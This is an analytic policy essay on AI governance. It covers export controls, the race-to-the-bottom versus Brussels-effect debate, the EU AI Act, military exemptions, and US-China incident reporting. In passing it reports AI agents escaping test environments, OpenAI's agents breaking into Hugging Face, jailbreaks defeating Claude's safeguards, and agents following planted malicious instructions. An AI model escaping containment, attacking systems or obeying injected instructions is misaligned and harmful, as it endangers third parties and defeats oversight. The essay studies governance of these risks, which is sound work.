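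Open-weight models resemble encryption software in that no government can keep either within its borders after publication. Volunteers could keep improving TrueCrypt after its developers left because they needed only the source code. Someone who copies a model's weights can run and adapt it cheaply, but to train a better model from scratch they also need the data, methods and computers. Controls could therefore produce hundreds of foreign AI products, like the foreign encryption products counted in the surveys, while frontier training stayed where it was.

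The government's demands also differ. The satellite and encryption rules stopped American companies selling to foreigners. Of the recent American measures, the June order and the November chip rule resemble them most. The Pentagon's insistence on "any lawful use" doesn't restrict foreign sales. It might still put off foreign customers who don't want a supplier so close to the American military, or staff who object to the work, but we can learn little about either effect from the history of satellites and encryption.

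It may also be too early to see an effect. Alcatel began marketing its satellite three years after the 1999 rules, and none reached orbit on a Chinese rocket until 2005. The June order lasted 18 days, but even a short ban might matter if customers expect another. Many satellite companies complained about uncertainty as much as about outright refusals.

### Evidence that training had moved

The new offices in London and Zurich show that developers want to hire people there. To find out whether frontier training is moving, researchers would need to know in which country each frontier model's largest training run took place and who owned the computers. If they went by each developer's headquarters instead, they would wrongly count a company that had moved only its headquarters, and would miss an American company that trained its next model in Abu Dhabi.

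Data centre construction abroad is a poor measure of whether defence controls are driving AI development out of the United States. After a company has trained a model, it needs many chips to answer customers' requests, and it has good reasons to put some of them near those customers. A large American-owned data centre in Finland could serve European users for years without training anything. Useful figures would separate training from serving customers and show how much of the training capacity abroad belongs to companies outside American control.

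Staff data would have to be just as specific. A developer could employ 800 people in London, most of them in sales, while the team that designs its training runs stayed in San Francisco. Useful data would include where the senior members of that team live and whether those who leave the United States go on to train frontier models elsewhere.

To link a move to defence controls, researchers would also need to date it by the decision to build or relocate. Dating it by the opening would cause the same confusion that launch dates caused in the satellite figures. Researchers could then compare developers subject to the controls with those not subject to them. If both groups moved abroad at the same rate, cheap electricity or easier visas would be the more likely explanation. Trump's threatened tax on overseas data centres would complicate the comparison, because it could deter some companies from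 leaving.

Customers would probably react before developers did. In the space survey, by Hoffner's count, 257 respondents said the controls had led foreign organisations to avoid American products or design them out, more than ten times as many as had moved any work abroad. The equivalent in AI would be a bank or ministry whose contracts barred suppliers from relying on an American model. Such clauses could spread while every frontier model was still trained in the United States or China. But they would give a developer elsewhere a group of customers willing to pay for a model because it is not American, which no neutral hub can yet offer.

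## Whether competing jurisdictions lower or raise safety standards

A host country could compete for AI developers by setting looser rules than other countries do, or by setting rules strict enough that customers trust any model that passes. A bank that refuses to depend on an American model, for example, still wants to know that the alternative is safe. Each strategy has a well-developed theory behind it.

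### How competition could lower standards

In the pessimistic theory, safety rules cost companies money, companies can move, and governments want the jobs and tax revenue that companies bring. One government loosens its rules to attract a developer, its neighbours do the same to keep theirs, and all end up with weaker rules than any would have chosen alone. Critics of globalisation made this argument about pollution and corporate tax, and called it a race to the bottom. But Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, points out that companies did not flee to pollution havens or low-tax countries in large numbers, though she accepts there were some exceptions.

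Developers could also cut safety without moving to another jurisdiction, because they fear losing to a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, set by luck, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

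A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a number μ. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting an equally careful rival win, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at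 least *en*, they choose complete safety.

The result changes when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. Calling that lead Δ, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. With μ set at 1, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

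| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and so does a greater role for skill. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, except when the race depends mostly on skill and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams neglect safety precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

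"Racing to the Precipice", by Armstrong and colleagues, models a race to build AI and finds that it is safest when developers know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. This is an argument against developers being open about their progress, although the paper also notes that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. The model does not cover sharing safety methods, which would presumably help.

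Dividing into blocs would probably raise enmity between developers, because one tied to its country's armed forces has more to fear from a foreign rival's success than one that only competes for customers. It would affect the number of teams less, because the neutral hubs have no frontier developer to add.

The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity on the model's scale, and the model assumes a single winner and leaves out customers and law. If a law required every team to keep its safety at 0.8 or higher, the risk of disaster in the model could not exceed 20 per cent, whoever won. If the law bound only some teams, the others could overtake them by taking fewer precautions. A strict rule in one country might then do more to change who wins than to make the winner safer.

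### How a strict market can raise standards

The optimistic theory relies on customers being much harder to move than companies. The political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect", in which manufacturers had to meet California's strict environmental and consumer rules to sell there. Making everything to one standard was often cheaper than running two production lines, so they applied the same rules to goods sold elsewhere.

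Bradford extended the idea to the European Union and called it the Brussels effect. She argues that a jurisdiction can set rules for the world if it has a large market, is willing to adopt strict rules, and has regulators able to enforce them. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily leave, such as sales to consumers, and companies must find it impossible or too expensive to keep different standards in different markets. Once companies have adapted, they may lobby their own governments to adopt the European rule so that domestic competitors bear the same costs.

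Data protection is the usual example. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, cite a finding that 58 per cent of popular websites offered American users the rights under EU data protection law to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere, though American law did not generally require this.

Siegmann and Anderljung applied the theory to the AI Act while it was still a proposal. They estimated that the EU makes up at least 15 per cent of the world AI market, enough to make most large companies want to stay. Whether a company that stays also sells its European version elsewhere depends largely on how early in production the rule applies. If a rule requires different training data, selling a separate version elsewhere means training and maintaining two models, which is expensive. If it only requires a notice that the user is talking to a machine,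 the company can easily show the notice only in Europe.

### An illustrative developer

A simple example with invented figures shows when competition between jurisdictions switches from lowering safety standards to raising them. A developer has yearly sales of $10 billion and makes 50 cents of profit on each additional dollar of sales. It is based in a strict country, where complying with safety rules costs $200 million a year more than in a lax one. Moving would cost $600 million, or $100 million a year if spread over six years. But the strict country issues a safety certificate that some customers require, and the developer would lose it by leaving.

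The developer leaves if lax rules would save it more each year than the cost of moving plus the profit it would lose by giving up the certificate. With these figures, it leaves if the certificate is worth less than $100 million a year in profit, which is the profit on $200 million in sales, or 2 per cent of its total sales.

Suppose instead that the developer starts in the lax country and could win the same customers by moving to the strict one, at the same cost. It moves if *L* is greater than *S* + *M*, which is $300 million a year. This happens if more than 6 per cent of sales depend on the certificate. If the share is between 2 and 6 per cent, developers stay where they are.

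Competition between jurisdictions switches between lowering and raising standards where *L* equals *S*, which here is 4 per cent of sales. Because of the cost of moving, developers stay where they are within a range on either side of that point. A government that wants to attract developers has a reason to loosen its rules below that range, but does better above it by making its certificate more credible.

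The outcome depends on how much the rules cost. If the rules also delayed every release, compliance might cost $1 billion a year instead of $200 million. The developer would then leave unless at least 18 per cent of its sales depended on the certificate.

It matters even more whether the rules depend on where a company is based or on where it sells. Suppose $150 million of the original $200 million comes from rules that cover any model sold in the strict country, wherever the developer is based. Moving then saves only $50 million a year and costs $100 million, so the developer stays even if no customer cares about the certificate. The EU's AI Act works largely this way, so a developer that moves to Singapore still has to follow it when selling in Europe.

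The developer also has to choose whether to sell the strict version everywhere or to sell a second version, with fewer safeguards, outside the strict country. Suppose the second version would earn an extra $80 million a year. If it needed separate training that cost $300 million a year, the developer would sell only the strict version. If it needed only a different filter that cost $5 million, the developer would sell both.

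Nobody knows how much a certificate would be worth, because no country yet issues one that plays this role for frontier models. The closest equivalent is a signature on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Schwab and colleagues note that the code gives signatories a way to demonstrate compliance, but not the legal presumption of compliance that comes with following an official EU technical standard. No such standard exists yet for these models.

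### The rules on powerful models

The EU has the most demanding rules of any large market. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), providers of general-purpose models have been required since August 2025 to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs in this category.

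| Jurisdiction | Binding safety duties on developers of powerful models | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Testing, risk assessment and incident reports | No official technical standard for models yet |
| California | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | No duty to report near misses |
| New York | Similar duties from January 2027 | Not yet in force |
| South Korea | Risk assessment and management | No incident reporting under its AI law |
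| Britain | None, but a state institute tests models | Developers choose whether to take part |
| Switzerland | None | No state evaluation duties either |
| Singapore | None, but the state publishes testing methods | Use of the methods is voluntary |
| Japan | None, but ministries issue guidance | The guidance has no legal force |
| China | Security assessments for many services offered to the public | Services offered only abroad fall outside the main rules |

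Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the first half of 2026, 3 per cent of a year's revenue would be nearly $1 billion. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

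The EU has also delayed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring until December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices until August 2028. The official reasons were that technical standards were late and some national authorities were not ready, although the delay could look like the start of a race to the bottom. But the amending law left the duties on powerful models in place and banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

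Strict rules spread only if someone enforces them, and the EU has only just begun to enforce its own. The AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In early November it sent more to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that developers had reported incidents as the law requires, but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the Commission could open investigations. Later that month, civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to support full enforcement (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

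It is also unclear how independent the testing has to be. Virkkunen told reporters that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts. Schwab and colleagues read the Act as requiring testing, but not by outside experts. The difference greatly affects the value of a European certificate, because customers have less reason to trust a test that a developer ran on its own model.

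The United States has no comparable federal law. In September 2026 the White House and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce. The main binding rules for most American frontier developers are therefore those of California, where they have their headquarters. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold ten times as high as the EU's.

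A developer that moved from San Francisco to London, Zurich or Singapore would thus have fewer binding safety duties. If lax rules were a strong attraction, these cities should already be drawing developers' headquarters away from California. They have attracted offices and researchers, but the companies mostly credit local talent for this. None of the large American developers has moved its head office, so either the savings are small or moving costs too much.

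China doesn't fit either theory well. Its government regulates AI companies more strictly than the American government does in some respects, but it has little desire to restrict its own use of AI. Chinese rules also don't spread easily to other countries. Siegmann and Anderljung observe that companies selling in both China and the West often already have separate products for each, as ByteDance does with TikTok. A developer with two versions saves little by applying Chinese rules to both.

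### What twenty middle powers have enacted

If strict EU rules spread to other governments, they should appear in the laws of countries without a frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues looked for them in twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. They read laws, guidance, strategies and bills adopted or published by 30 July 2026, and recorded each provision on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions or serious incidents. They also recorded where they had searched and found nothing.

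A study of twenty jurisdictions found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 provisions are binding and in force, of which the EU has 26 and Brazil 18. Ten jurisdictions, including Switzerland and Japan, have no such binding provisions of their own. Sixteen of the twenty address at least three of the study's four subjects, so governments broadly agree on what needs attention but differ much more on whether to impose binding requirements.

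The study counts 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, and 90 of them allow or require self-assessment. Only two provisions call for testing how much a model adds to what its user could already do, which matters for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. Many provisions name a test without specifying what counts as passing. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

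According to the study's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. But the study's detailed findings include Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act, a binding evaluation provision that applies to companies that build models. South Korea is probably best described as a partial exception. Its law has a computing threshold like the EU's, but it does not name catastrophic risks such as loss of control over an AI system.

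There is limited support for the theory that European law spreads to other governments. Some countries have borrowed the EU's category of high-risk uses, but none in the sample has adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills with binding duties, but none has passed. Chile's bill closely follows the EU's law. Chilean experts whom the researchers consulted said that academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed the bill at public hearings, and that the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

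Experts who reviewed the Swiss findings thought Switzerland had legislated so little partly because it relies on the EU AI Act's reach beyond the EU's borders. A Swiss developer that wants customers in the EU has to follow the Act. A strict neighbour can therefore raise standards in a country that passes no law of its own, though only for products that cross the border.

The findings do not support a race to the bottom either, because they come from a single point in time and can't show whether rules are getting stricter or looser. They do show that most of these governments impose few binding duties on developers, so they have little room to attract developers by loosening safety rules. Britain has 44 provisions, one of the highest totals in the study, but 12 are binding and none of those applies to providers of general-purpose models.

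The study also measures only what documents require. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", so Japan's lack of binding rules may make its system look weaker than it is. The EU's lead may also look larger than it is, because the researchers based their categories partly on the AI Act. The study excludes defence and national security.

### What the defence exclusions leave out

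The AI Act does not apply to systems that a company supplies exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the EU had limited power to regulate these systems. South Korea's law has a similar exclusion for AI that serves solely national defence or security, and a presidential decree defines its scope. The Council of Europe's AI convention, the only binding international treaty on AI, excludes national defence and lets its members exempt activities that protect national security.

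The words "exclusively" and "solely" limit the military exemption. If a European defence ministry buys the same chatbot as everyone else, the developer still has to follow the AI Act, but a separate system built for the armed forces can fall outside it. The underlying model remains covered if the developer also sells it to civilians in Europe, but the changes the developer makes for the military customer, such as removing refusals, may not be.

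The Act doesn't require the developer of such a system to test how it behaves once its refusals are removed, or to report accidents in the field. Its bans on practices such as some kinds of biometric surveillance don't apply either. Other laws still apply, including the law of war and constitutional limits on spying. Armed forces also have their own procedures for testing weapons, and good reasons to want equipment that works. But governments often keep their rules in this area secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a rule is missing or just unpublished. Schwab and colleagues excluded these rules because of that secrecy.

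Both limits that Anthropic refused to drop fall in this gap, because the AI Act would not have stopped a company from supplying a military system for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic tried to set the limits by contract, but since the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a developer that insists on such terms risks exclusion from defence work. Advocates of alignment want legislatures to settle these limits, but most of the AI laws those legislatures have written leave them out.

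The exclusions therefore matter more in a security-aligned bloc, where developers do more of their work for armed forces. A developer there could meet strict rules for its civilian products but have few AI-specific duties for its military ones. Its country's written standards might match or exceed those of a neutral hub while a growing share of its most dangerous work fell outside them.

### How developers have behaved

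In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy and promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that promise. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company also committed to publishing plans for its safety work and reports on the risks of its models.

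This is close to what the race model predicts. When teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, so a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. Anthropic's new policy also makes a pause depend on the size of the company's lead. The company could reply that if a careful developer pauses alone, a less careful one may win. The model supports this too, because only the winner's precautions count. Both readings assume that developers cannot rely on one another to stop.

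Competition, rather than pressure from the Pentagon, is probably the main reason for Anthropic's new safety policy, even though it took effect on the day Amodei met Hegseth. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, but the company kept them. Completely rewriting a safety policy also usually takes longer than a week or two.

The change at Anthropic is evidence that companies are racing, not that countries are undercutting each other's rules. No foreign government had tempted Anthropic with looser rules, and several of its main rivals are in the same state. California's SB 53 didn't prevent the change. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain important changes to it, but largely lets them decide what it contains. Such a law makes it visible when a company weakens its framework, which may discourage some companies from doing so, but it sets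 no minimum standard.

It is harder to establish whether developers use one set of safeguards worldwide. As Schwab and colleagues explain, the argument that only the paperwork has to differ in Europe rests on a contrast with data protection. Data protection rules forced companies to rebuild the systems that store and process data, and once they had done so, running a weaker parallel system elsewhere made little sense.

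The June dispute over Fable 5 supports the idea of a single worldwide standard, because the new classifier that settled it also reached customers in London and Tokyo, whose governments had not asked for one. Siegmann and Anderljung had thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because they did not expect American rules to be stricter than Europe's. The American government did raise a safeguard worldwide here, but it used an export ban. Bradford treats threats of that kind as coercion, distinct from the pull of a large market.

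Other evidence suggests that safeguards vary by customer more than by country. Anthropic set weaker safeguards for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5, and looser terms for the Pentagon than for commercial customers. These cases suggest that a developer can vary some safeguards cheaply after training. If so, developers may meet one country's strict rules with a separate version for that country, and the rules may not spread by themselves.

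A developer can also leave a product out of a strict market. In 2024 Meta withheld image-processing versions of its Llama models from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment there. Europeans got neither the risks nor the benefits of those models, and safeguards elsewhere did not change. Withholding products becomes more expensive as the European AI market grows.

The EU's new ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent should provide a better test. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a general image tool breaks the ban if its safeguards don't reliably prevent such images and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get them without significant technical changes. The law firm lists several safeguards that could count, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output, but thinks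 terms of use alone would probably not be enough.

Cleaning the training data changes the model for everyone, but a developer that relies on an output filter can switch it on in Dublin and off in a country without such a ban. The developer might still keep the filter on everywhere to protect its reputation. Researchers could test whether only European customers get the stricter safeguards by sending the same prompts from both places and comparing the refusals. It is too early to expect results, because the ban took effect only on 2 December.

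## Whether safety cooperation survives the division

A strict law protects people only where somebody can enforce it. If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in California and shut down a hospital in Shanghai, European fines and California's reporting rules would do little for the patients. To reduce risks of this kind, governments have to share information they would normally keep secret, and some kinds of cooperation require much more of this than others. Scientists can review published evidence together while disclosing almost nothing secret. Joint testing requires opening a model to outsiders, warning other countries about an accident requires admitting that it happened, and a limit on military or commercial AI is of little use unless somebody can check that the other side keeps it.

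### Shared science

The main joint review of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the EU, nominated members to its advisory panel. The panel gave only technical feedback, and neither it nor the report endorses any policy, so a government that backed the report committed itself to very little.

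The United States declined to back the second International AI Safety Report, its chair Yoshua Bengio confirmed, although it had backed the first a year earlier. American politics explains the refusal better than a wish to protect secrets, because contributing to the report did not require disclosing any, and China took part despite having secrets of its own. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of a new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach.

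Both projects went ahead without American support. Researchers can also cooperate without asking their governments. In April 2025 Singapore brought together about a hundred researchers from 11 countries, including people from American developers and Chinese universities. Their *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists problems in assessing risk, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of them after release. It argues that competitors can share some safety work without losing their competitive advantage, as rival aircraft makers do. No government had to sign it, which is probably one reason Chinese and American researchers could agree on it.

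Sharing science is easy because it relies mostly on public information, but that is also its main weakness. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The UN panel later said the incident had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards, according to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a comment piece in the Indian newspaper The Tribune. But the panel could study the attack only after the companies involved had disclosed it. Outsiders have to test a dangerous model to learn about it before it causes harm.

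### Joint testing

A useful test of a frontier model requires both the developer and the tester to reveal sensitive information. The developer has to give the tester access to a model it may not have released yet, sometimes with the refusals switched off. The tester has to reveal its questions, and a good set of questions about biological weapons shows what its experts consider dangerous. Anyone who sees the results then learns how far ahead the developer is. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge can make developers take more risks.

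The governments that test together have mostly avoided these problems by choosing easy cases. In November 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, without China.

For the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They gave it questions on academic subjects, checked whether it invented facts that were missing from a text, and tried it in several languages. The main purpose was to learn how different laboratories could run the same test and get comparable results.

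Singapore led a larger exercise in 2025. Testers translated more than 6,000 prompts and tried them on two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. The prompts covered crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get round the safeguards, which were somewhat weaker outside English. The testers also used a language model to grade the answers, but found that people still had to check the grades. In a third exercise that year, the members tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking ability, again mainly to improve their methods.

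These exercises found real problems, but they are weak evidence that rivals can test models together. The members were mostly American allies and partners, and the weights of the models in the first two exercises were already public, so nobody had to share a secret model.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name describes a narrower purpose of agreeing on how to measure models without saying what governments should do about the results. Critics can fairly call this a retreat, but it may have kept the United States in the network, because an American administration that dislikes international regulation can stay in a group that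 only compares measurements.

The United States can also test Chinese models without China's help. In September 2025 the American centre published an evaluation of open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. The test may well be sound, but a Chinese developer would have less reason to hand over an unreleased model after seeing its models' weaknesses used to argue against foreign AI.

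### Britain's access to American models

Britain's AI Security Institute goes much further than the network, because American developers let it test models before release. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They examined what Claude could do in biology, hacking and software development, and the American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks defeated its safeguards in most cases. Two governments can therefore test an unreleased model together and publish an unflattering result, at least when they are close allies and the developer agrees.

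That agreement is the institute's only legal basis for access, since no British law requires a developer to grant it. The arrangement has worked because Anthropic gets skilled testers and the British government learns about dangers early, as it did with Mythos Preview in April 2026.

The June export order showed how easily a third party could interrupt the arrangement. Under its terms, everyone lost access to Fable 5, including the institute's British testers, who had just helped to test its safeguards. It is unclear whether the testers kept some separate access during the 18 days.

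The agreement that ended the order gave the American government earlier access to Anthropic's models but did nothing to protect British testing in the next dispute. If a court decided that remote use of a model is an export, the Commerce Department could also require a licence for a foreign government's tests. Export officials would worry most about a model with its safeguards removed for testing. So joint testing between allies could break down even if neither wanted to end it.

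### A warning line between Washington and Beijing

A warning can be much shorter than a test report, so it ought to be easier for rivals to exchange. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the talks as the countries' first AI dialogue under their existing trade negotiations.

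Five days later Xi Jinping ended a state visit to Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit closed without a formal AI agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the short statements both governments then issued, which promise a dialogue on risks and benefits, another meeting in November and a channel for reporting incidents. The statements differ mainly in what they call the dialogue, which is the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the White House version and the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one.

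Neither statement defines an incident. The Tribune's commentator compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and thinks the hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. There is no shared definition of an AI incident. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested several definitions. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, a threshold that would produce far fewer calls than Triolo's.

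Neither government can warn the other about an incident it doesn't know about. Triolo says both would first need to require their big AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal law for frontier developers, so its officials would depend on California's rules, voluntary reports or the press. A legal duty would help, but the European Commission still learned of some incidents from newspapers despite a reporting requirement in EU law.

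Another delay followed the Hugging Face attack. The agents attacked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, the US government could have told China nothing useful for about a week, during which the Chinese government might already have concluded that the American state was attacking it.

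A prompt warning could prevent that misunderstanding, but it would also reveal that an American developer had a model able to break into well-defended systems and could not control it. The warning might lead Chinese hackers to the weakness the agent had used, if it was still open. The receiving government would have to decide whether to believe the message, since a government that had launched a deliberate attack could call it an accident. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks, but officials may not be able to tell them apart in the first hours. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension if the two governments find a way to protect sensitive information.

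### What has happened since September

The two governments kept talking through the autumn. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected them to exchange good practice in testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is a modest step, because a tester can explain a method without showing anyone the model. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

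On 16 November the Commerce Department issued its rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese customers, and two Chinese ministries objected. The new chip controls did not stop Xi and Trump from meeting in Shenzhen three days later. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) still count the chip controls among the main threats to the wider détente.

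The next round was due on 27 November, again as part of the trade negotiations, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is not clear whether it took place or what it produced. Attaching the AI talks to the trade talks gives them regular meetings and senior officials, but a quarrel over tariffs could then stop both sets of talks. China has broken off talks on a dangerous technology before, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 in protest at arms sales to Taiwan.

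Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the United States and China can achieve together. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so neither side wants to concede much. This still allows for a telephone line but makes it much harder to agree on limits.

### What governments have signed

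At the international summits, the great powers have mostly avoided declarations that asked much of them.

| Declaration | What it asks for | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris AI summit, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Declined | Signed |
| Military AI summit (REAIM), Spain, February 2026 | 20 principles for armed forces | Declined | Declined |
| Delhi AI summit, February 2026 | Voluntary cooperation on secure and trustworthy AI | Signed | Signed |
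| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Mandatory tests, outside review and shared incident reports | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Britain also declined to sign in Paris, saying that the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security. It signed the military principles in Spain, as did France, Germany and South Korea, but only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government wants responsible limits but fears that its rivals will ignore them. More than 80 countries agreed to the text in Delhi, partly because it was voluntary and general.

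These votes don't follow the line between a security-aligned and a neutral bloc. In Paris, Britain sided with the United States, and France sided with China. The 22 leaders who signed the September call represented 20 countries and the EU. They included members of the American group, such as Australia, alongside Singapore, the Emirates and Kazakhstan, which also belongs to China's WAICO. The signatories want the UN to consider a body that could set standards, check compliance and convene governments when a model crosses a threshold. They have in mind something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Without the two countries that produce nearly all frontier models, such a body would have few important laboratories to inspect.

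After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Bessent's wording leaves the rule's scope uncertain. In one sentence quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he applied the rule to "any military decisions" and then said AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A small drone choosing a target would fall under the first phrase but might not fall under the second, which might therefore allow many of the autonomous weapons that Anthropic refused to support. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise in November 2024 that humans, not AI, would control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

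TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. To be confident of it, each country's inspectors would need to see how the other's commanders use their software in combat, which is among the most important military secrets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American policy institute, says the Chinese armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an opponent does. Requiring an officer to approve each step would slow the system down, so each side would gain by secretly leaving the officer out.

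Trump's position on wider AI rules is unclear. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

### Slowing down and letting evaluators in

Some developers have proposed limits of their own. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for others. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

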